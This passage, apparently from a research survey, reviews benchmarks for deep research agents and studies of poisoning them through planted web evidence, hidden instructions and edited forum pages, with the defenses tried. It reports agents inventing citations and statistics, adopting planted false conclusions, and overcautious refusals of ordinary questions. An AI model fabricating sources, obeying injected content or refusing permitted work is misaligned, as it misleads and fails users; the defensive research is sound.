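| Concludes that town A grew faster | 0.8 | Fail |
| Names the statistics office as the source of the 2010 counts | 0.6 | Pass |
| Presents the figures in a table | 0.2 | Pass |

The report scores 0.8 / 2.6 = 31%. A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so the report could contain ten invented facts about town A and still score 31%.

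The judge can also compare the report with a reference report on the same question, as in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and Xie and colleagues' training method.

To check citations, the judge extracts each statement and the URL cited for it, and a program fetches the page. The judge then decides whether the page supports the statement. This can catch invented facts but not omissions.

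### DeepResearch Bench

Du and colleagues' benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Experts wrote the tasks, and the mix of topics follows that of 44,019 research requests people made to a chatbot.

A method called RACE measures the quality of the writing and analysis. For each task, the judge writes criteria for comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, and decides how much each should count. It then gives the report a weighted score *s* and the reference report a score *s*ᵣ. The final score is

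100*s* / (*s* + *s*ᵣ)

so a report as good as the reference gets 50. A separate method, FACT, checks citations. Its citation accuracy is the share of distinct cited statements that their pages support. These are some of the results from 2025:

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
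| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7 | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |

Gemini's reports contained the most supported statements, but also roughly 25 unsupported ones each, compared with about three in Perplexity's.

Xiaoyi DeepResearch led the RACE ranking on DeepResearch Bench's project page as of 16 April 2026 with 57.00, followed by Cellcog Max with 56.67. A score of 57 means the judge gave the report about a third more marks than the reference. Scores can't go much higher. If the reference earns 70% of the available marks, even a perfect report scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8.

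The RACE judge agreed with human experts on which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. The judge therefore does about as well as another expert, though experts often disagree about which report is better.

RACE's four dimensions don't include accuracy, and the scaffold strips out the citation formatting before the judge reads the report, so a report with invented facts can still score well. The reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scores could favor reports written in a similar way.

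### LifeSearch

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 203 Chinese and English tasks from work and everyday life, such as comparing companies or finding government data. Paid workers wrote the initial requests. Experts refined them and wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, which took more than 4,500 hours in total. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document.

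The researchers ran 12 models three times each in August 2026, using the same ReAct scaffold with search, page reading and code. A model's score is the weighted share of criteria that its reports meet, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Score (%) | Steps per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 86.2 | 51,500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 48,900 |
| Hy4 Preview | 49.7 | 40.0 | 33,600 |
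| GLM-5.3 | 49.2 | 22.3 | 49,300 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.5 | 25.0 | 33,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.9 | 21.1 | 30,400 |
| Kimi-K3 | 45.8 | 18.7 | 28,200 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 43.1 | 23.7 | 12,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 35,400 |
| Hy3 | 38.9 | 31.0 | 17,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.1 | 11.0 | 18,200 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 34.7 | 17.8 | 14,900 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both answer about 90% of BrowseComp questions correctly, but even GPT-5.6 Sol averaged below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. Being able to find obscure facts is therefore not enough to meet all the requirements of a report. Models that took more steps tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.76), but the models also differ in other ways, so this does not show that extra searching caused the higher scores.

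Three failures recurred. Reports left out requested figures, dates or sources, even when they read well. Agents, especially Hy4 Preview, used current data when the task set an earlier cutoff date. Doubao and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes asked a question and stopped, although no one was there to answer. Asking can be the right choice in ordinary use, so this last failure partly reflects the test.

People also ranked seven models' reports on 30 of the tasks. Their ranking closely matched the benchmark's, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and the same top four. This agreement supports the benchmark's ranking but does not show that a score of 63% means a report is 63% complete. The judge also does not open the cited pages, so LifeSearch provides little evidence about whether those pages support the claims.

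### Common failures in reports

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, introduced a test called FINDER and a classification of failures called DEFT. FINDER takes the 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, adds more detailed instructions, and attaches 419 checklist items. For DEFT, five language models labeled failures in about 1,000 reports, and experts helped reduce the labels to 14 types. These are the six most common:

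| Failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 19.0 |
| Not gathering enough outside information | 16.3 |
| Shallow analysis | 11.1 |
| Departing from the requested content or format | 10.7 |
| Misunderstanding the request | 10.6 |
| Not cross-checking important or conflicting information | 8.7 |

The first type, in full "strategic content fabrication", covers unsupported terms, methods and references that make a report look rigorous, much like the invented synthesis that Yu and colleagues found in trajectories. Despite the name, the study shows only that the content lacked support, not that the fabrication was intentional. The percentages, including the 19% for fabrication, are shares of all failures, not of all reports.

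FINDER's results also depend heavily on the measure. Tongyi DeepResearch met 67.5% of the checklist items, the second-best result of 13, but had the lowest RACE score. Gemini had the highest RACE score and met 63.0% of the items. Perplexity's citation accuracy was 5.3% on FINDER, compared with 90.2% on the original tasks. Harder instructions are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the grader may have had trouble reading its citations.

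### Does the cited page exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems on the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not work. The researchers searched for old copies of these pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They treated pages with an archived copy as real but since removed, and counted the other broken links, 3–13% of all links, as invented.

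Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The agents' figure largely reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which produced nearly three-quarters of their links and had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the search models.

The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high. The archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented.

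Failure rates also vary by subject. In a second set of 168,021 links from three search models, 5.4% of business links and 11.4% of theology links failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of healthcare and medicine links failed.

Agents can also invent the reference itself, with a plausible author and title. Onweller and colleagues cite a study that found fabrication rates of 11–57% across commercial models.

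### Does the page support the claim?

Onweller and colleagues checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Their 14 models included these:

| Model | Link works (%) | Same topic (%) | Supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
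| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

These support rates are much lower than the 78–94% that Du and colleagues found for the systems in their table. Onweller and colleagues use a stricter test, so the newer models are not necessarily worse. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the agent did not take from the cited page. They also check each page separately, so a growth rate calculated from a 2010 table on one page and a 2020 table on another could fail against both, even though the two together support it.

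In another experiment, the researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Longer research may also lead to more specific claims and more sentences that combine several pages, which this test tends to mark as unsupported. Reports based on two tool calls probably contain few citations, so the starting figures are uncertain.

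### Is every claim cited, and is the source sound?

A report can have accurate citations and still leave most of its claims uncited. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that have a supporting one, while citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. If a report makes 100 claims that need a citation, and 60 have a supporting citation, 10 have one that doesn't support them and 30 have none, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60 / 70, or about 86%.

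*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, three open systems that ranked highly on DeepResearch Bench. TrajectoryKit's RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, which confirms that RACE can miss serious problems with evidence.

An uncited sentence may rely on a citation earlier in the paragraph. *DEER*, a benchmark for expert reports, checks for an earlier source before classifying such a sentence as unsourced.

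Fewer studies measure whether the sources are sound. DEER scores their reliability and diversity, and *DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, includes sources among its eight audit measures. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. A forum can be a good source for people's experience of a product but is a poor one for the dose of a drug. A page on a respectable site can also be wrong, and a report that cites it accurately will repeat the error.

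### Which agent introduced the error?

In a team of agents, a claim may pass through several summaries before it reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues test each agent only against its own inputs, so they don't blame it for a mistake it received. They distinguish four types of error, illustrated here with the census example:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent writes that a new factory caused town B's growth, which none of its inputs mention. |
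| Reliance on uncited input | The agent uses a population figure from a note that gives no source. |
| Uncited output | The note cites the statistics office, but the agent drops the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | The agent gives a growth rate based on two tables but cites only one. |

For each sentence, a judge first extracts every passage in the agent's inputs that supports it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination. The judge then removes passages without citations and checks again. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input. Finally, the judge keeps only the passages covered by the sentence's own citations, and the sentence passes if those fully support it.

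To trace an error in the final report, the researchers start with the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent passes the test, they check the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue until they find an error or reach the original page.

They applied the method to 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks. For some of the agents, the table compares how often each made mistakes with how many of the errors in the final report began with that agent.

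| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake (%) | Share of errors in final reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summarizing several pages | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5 | 100.0 |

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as its researcher, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced to the orchestrator. This may be partly because the tracing method stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

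About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the share was 30% among errors that began at the orchestrator. Most of the other errors were claims that the agent's inputs supported but a reader could not verify from the citations. In MS-Agent, some reports cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of web pages. Hallucinations were a more serious problem in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. They made up 95% of its errors, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

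Agents were most reliable when they worked from one page at a time. The error rate for these cases was 3.8% in AI-Q's extracts and 0.9% in MS-Agent's summaries.

The method matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the shares are approximate. The method also needs a full log of the run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 systems for automated science released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

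### Remedies

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 English tasks. They either replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages it cited, or told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
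| Instruction about citations | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources and did not noticeably affect report quality. But the standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so a 5-point gain on this many tasks could be partly due to chance.

Broken links are easier to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks for an archived copy, so they could replace bad links before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6% figure for dead links, but the improvement is large either way. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool does not check whether the linked page supports the claim.

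An agent could also tell the reader how confident it is in each claim. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, divide a report into small questions and answer each with a model trained to update a confidence score as it thinks, searches and reads. To test such scores, researchers can group answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

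Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If an agent gives every answer with 80% confidence but only half are right, the error is 0.30.

On short-answer questions from xbench-DeepSearch, Yuan and colleagues' model had a normalized error of 0.34, only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36. They did not measure calibration on the claims in reports. The full system's RACE score was 34.1, below the 46.5 they list for OpenAI's agent. In one of their examples, the model's confidence about an investor's principles rose from 3 to 8 after it opened a page that contained only the sentence it had already seen in the search results.

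### How far to trust models as graders

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model's judgment. Wang, Jin and colleagues compared 11 judge setups with human labels on 402 criteria. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort, was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.5 without reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0% of the criteria, but was right on only 75.6%. Taking a majority vote of three runs barely improved accuracy, because the judges mostly repeated their mistakes.

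Errors by the judge can also make differences between systems look smaller than they are. If the best judge were wrong about 15.7% of met criteria and 15.7% of unmet ones, a report that met 70% of its criteria would score about 0.70 × 0.843 + 0.30 × 0.157 = 64% on average, and one that met 30% would score about 36%.

Some developers also grade their own products. *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's benchmark based on requests from its users, ranked Perplexity's agent first. Anthropic used another Claude model as the judge when it measured Claude Mythos 5's DRACO score, which Steel.dev lists as 86.4%. The scores may be accurate, but a judge from a different company and a sample of human checks would make them more convincing.

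## What happens when web pages are wrong or written to mislead?

A page that a report cites accurately can still be wrong. Its author may have made a mistake, or the facts may have changed since it was written. Someone may also have planted false or slanted content to change what agents conclude. Other pages contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as an order to recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

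### Old pages, planted evidence and hidden instructions

Even a page that its owner keeps up to date can mislead an agent that receives an old copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four AI search services on 90 public pages each. Anthropic's service gave outdated answers for 20 pages, compared with 3 misses in a control test. For OpenAI, Google and xAI, outdated answers did not clearly outnumber the control misses. The search system in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) discards pages that are too old for the question, but its developers describe their date check as an approximation, and a new page can still repeat an old figure.

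Planted content has already fooled commercial products. In March 2026, a televised investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, as Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also reports prompt injections on thousands of real pages, mostly based on a small set of templates.

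In tests, planted evidence misled search agents much more often than hidden instructions did. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents recommend a chosen product or service in answer to 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Averaged over 13 models, hidden instructions worked in 0.3% of cases, false agreement among three apparently separate sources in 24.8%, and a fake authority backed by other sources that cited it in 37.2%. Across all types of attack, the success rate ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

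### Why the research loop is exposed

A bad web page can spoil the answer to a single search, and in a research loop it can also change what the agent looks for next. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into four stages and describes how outsiders can influence each one.

| Stage | What misleading content can affect |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which pages the agent finds and what they contain |
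| Planning | Which questions the agent asks next |
| Integration of evidence | Which claims the agent accepts when sources agree or conflict |
| Report | Which false claims appear with a citation, among many sound ones |

Of the 34 security studies they reviewed, only nine dealt with planning.

Looking for a second source is the natural protection, but it fails if the sources copied each other. Suppose a property site, a travel guide and a blog all took their figure of 23,310 for town B from the business directory. An agent looking for confirmation would find four pages with 23,310 and only one, from the statistics office, with 21,090. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes this mistake as counting copies of a claim instead of tracing them to their source.

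*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a stricter definition of agreement. If *R*(*u*) is the set of original sources behind a piece of evidence *u*, then *u* and *v* are independent only if both sets are known and

*R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅

All four pages with the wrong figure lead back to the directory, so they count as one source. Two reporters who each went to the same event would count as two sources because each gathered facts separately, according to the grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026).

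Models are much more likely to accept a false claim when several apparently independent sources agree on it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash accepted false claims in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Showing the same source several times made almost no difference.

Agents can also accept a false claim when better evidence is available. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an experiment that put one false article at the top of the search results and left the true articles below it. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false article's figure. Agents also neglect contradictions in ordinary runs, but in these runs doing so led to the wrong answer.

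### How one document can change a report

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often false documents change the conclusions of full reports. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. One set described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and said that 92% of research groups in the field used it. The researchers added the documents to the search results of two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without publishing anything online, and ran each system with three models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

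Without the added documents, no report did so. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. Whether the documents came first or last in the search results also made little difference.

The timing mattered more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the false documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear during later searches, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that reads a false document early still has time to find better evidence. But the test also made late documents harder to miss, which probably explains some of the gap. The researchers added them to the last set of results regardless of the query, while documents in the middle of a run appeared only if they matched a query.

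A document's appearance and attributed source also affected how often it misled reports. Documents that looked like research papers misled 61.0% of reports, while those that looked like forum posts misled 37.5%. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0%.

Before testing the agents, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search to check every document, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of the five were the models that later ran the agents. These three could identify a false document when checking it was their whole task, but often accepted it when it was one source among many.

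The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left its web search on. The agent was misled in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. These figures may overstate the risk from the open web, because an agent might reasonably give more weight to files from its user than to an unknown web page.

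### Planting text on pages that anyone can edit

If agents already rely on pages that anyone can edit, an attacker can mislead them without writing a convincing research paper. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open research systems with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Sites with user-generated content, mostly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the pages these systems found. For nearly every topic, the same page turned up for several differently worded questions, so one edit could affect many reports.

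To simulate an edit without changing the real page, the researchers used a program to add a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the search result before it reached the agent. The table shows the results of altering one page per topic.

| System | Agent received the altered text (% of runs) | Report cited the page (%) | Report mentioned the invented name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
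| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a citation rate of 38–51%, but in the results this figure is the share of reports that mentioned the invented name, counting only runs in which the agent received the altered text. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so current agents might do better.

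After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on dietary supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have required putting false content on the live web, so they could only compare the agents' citations. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent. Gemini's agent therefore seems more exposed to such attacks, but citations don't show everything an agent reads.

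### Influencing the research plan

False content can also change how an agent compares its options. Luo and colleagues tested this with 20 types of consumer product, using invented brands so the models could not answer from memory. They made one product clearly the best, and the agent always chose it when there was no planted content.

Pages that only promoted a worse product had almost no effect. The agent read and cited them but agreed with the majority of its sources. Other pages introduced a made-up standard of comparison that favored the worse product. When there were also many ordinary pages on the subject, the agent ranked that product first in 16% of runs and searched for the made-up standard in 72%, although the user had never mentioned it. When there were few ordinary pages, those figures were 28% and 88%.

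The three models differed in how much weight they gave the standard. When few ordinary pages were available, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the promoted product in 47.5% of runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 7.5%, even though all of its reports mentioned the standard. The experiment used a small artificial web with at most 18 ordinary pages per product type, so these rates don't predict how often the attack would succeed on the real web.

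### What defenses achieve and what they cost

Luo and colleagues tried four defenses against the made-up standard. The table combines the results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Defense | Chose the promoted product under attack (%) | Chose the best product without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Remove pages that contain instructions to an AI | 20.0 | 100.0 |
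| Drop queries that stray from the user's question | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8 | 86.2 |
| Flag ideas that come from a single site | 15.0 | 100.0 |

Removing pages with instructions stopped the few prompt injections that had worked and discarded no ordinary pages, but it used about 69% more tokens. It had no effect on the made-up standard, because the pages about it contained no instructions. Defenses that label page text as data, or train the model to follow only its user and developer, have the same limitation.

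Telling the agent to cross-check worked best, but partly because the agent reached fewer conclusions. Even without an attack, it declined to name a best product in 12.5% of runs.

Bi and colleagues found similar drawbacks when they warned ten shopping agents about planted content. The agents used 24.5% more tokens on average, and all ten gave slightly less useful answers. However, the share of runs in which an agent obtained independent evidence about a suspicious product rose from about 2% to 17%. The warning greatly reduced false recommendations by Kimi K3 but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all ten agents, it also worked less well when the false claims seemed better supported. The agents checked just as often but recommended the fake product in 38.6% of runs, compared with 28.6% when the claims had no apparent support.

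An agent can also be too suspicious to be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test by Chen and colleagues, but it gave no useful answer to any of ten ordinary questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but it recommended fake add-ons every time the researchers planted them in the search results.

Giving some sources less weight has drawbacks too. Blocking sites with user-generated content stops attacks through those sites, but it also removes people's real experiences, and other sites can still carry planted text. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The quality score barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they warn that it is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a less drastic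 method that scores each source's quality and records disagreements, but notes that early search results can still bias the report.

Flagging ideas that come from a single site is a simple way to trace claims to their origins. It did no harm in runs without an attack, but it helped little. When Luo and colleagues adapted the attack so that the standard seemed to come from more than one site, the defense lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

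Another option is to check the finished report. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify DeerFlow's reports claim by claim, which cut the share of reports with false conclusions from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Telling the first agent to verify its evidence instead cut the share to 37–57%. Using both methods gave the best result for two models but a worse result than either alone for the third. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

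A person can do this check instead, and *VeriTrace* recommends it before anyone uses a report in medicine, law or finance. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes linking each important claim to its evidence and showing contradictions, so that checking takes less time. The reader has to check where a cited page got its information as well as whether it supports the claim, because a planted page does support it. None of the experiments described here measured how many planted claims human readers would catch.

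Most of these defenses have been tested only against attacks that were not designed to defeat them. These include the warnings tested by Bi and colleagues, the checks tested by Zhu and colleagues and the site blocking tested by Zhang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues found almost no tests against attackers who know the defense, although such attackers have repeatedly beaten defenses against prompt injection. Telling the agent to cross-check still lowered the success rate of their own adapted attack from 18.8% to 6.9%, but they had designed that attack to defeat the single-site flag.

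Some defenses fail even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Zhang and colleagues tried three automatic detectors of unnatural text, which did only slightly better than chance. The planted text was more fluent than real forum posts, so filtering out the least natural text would have removed the real posts first.
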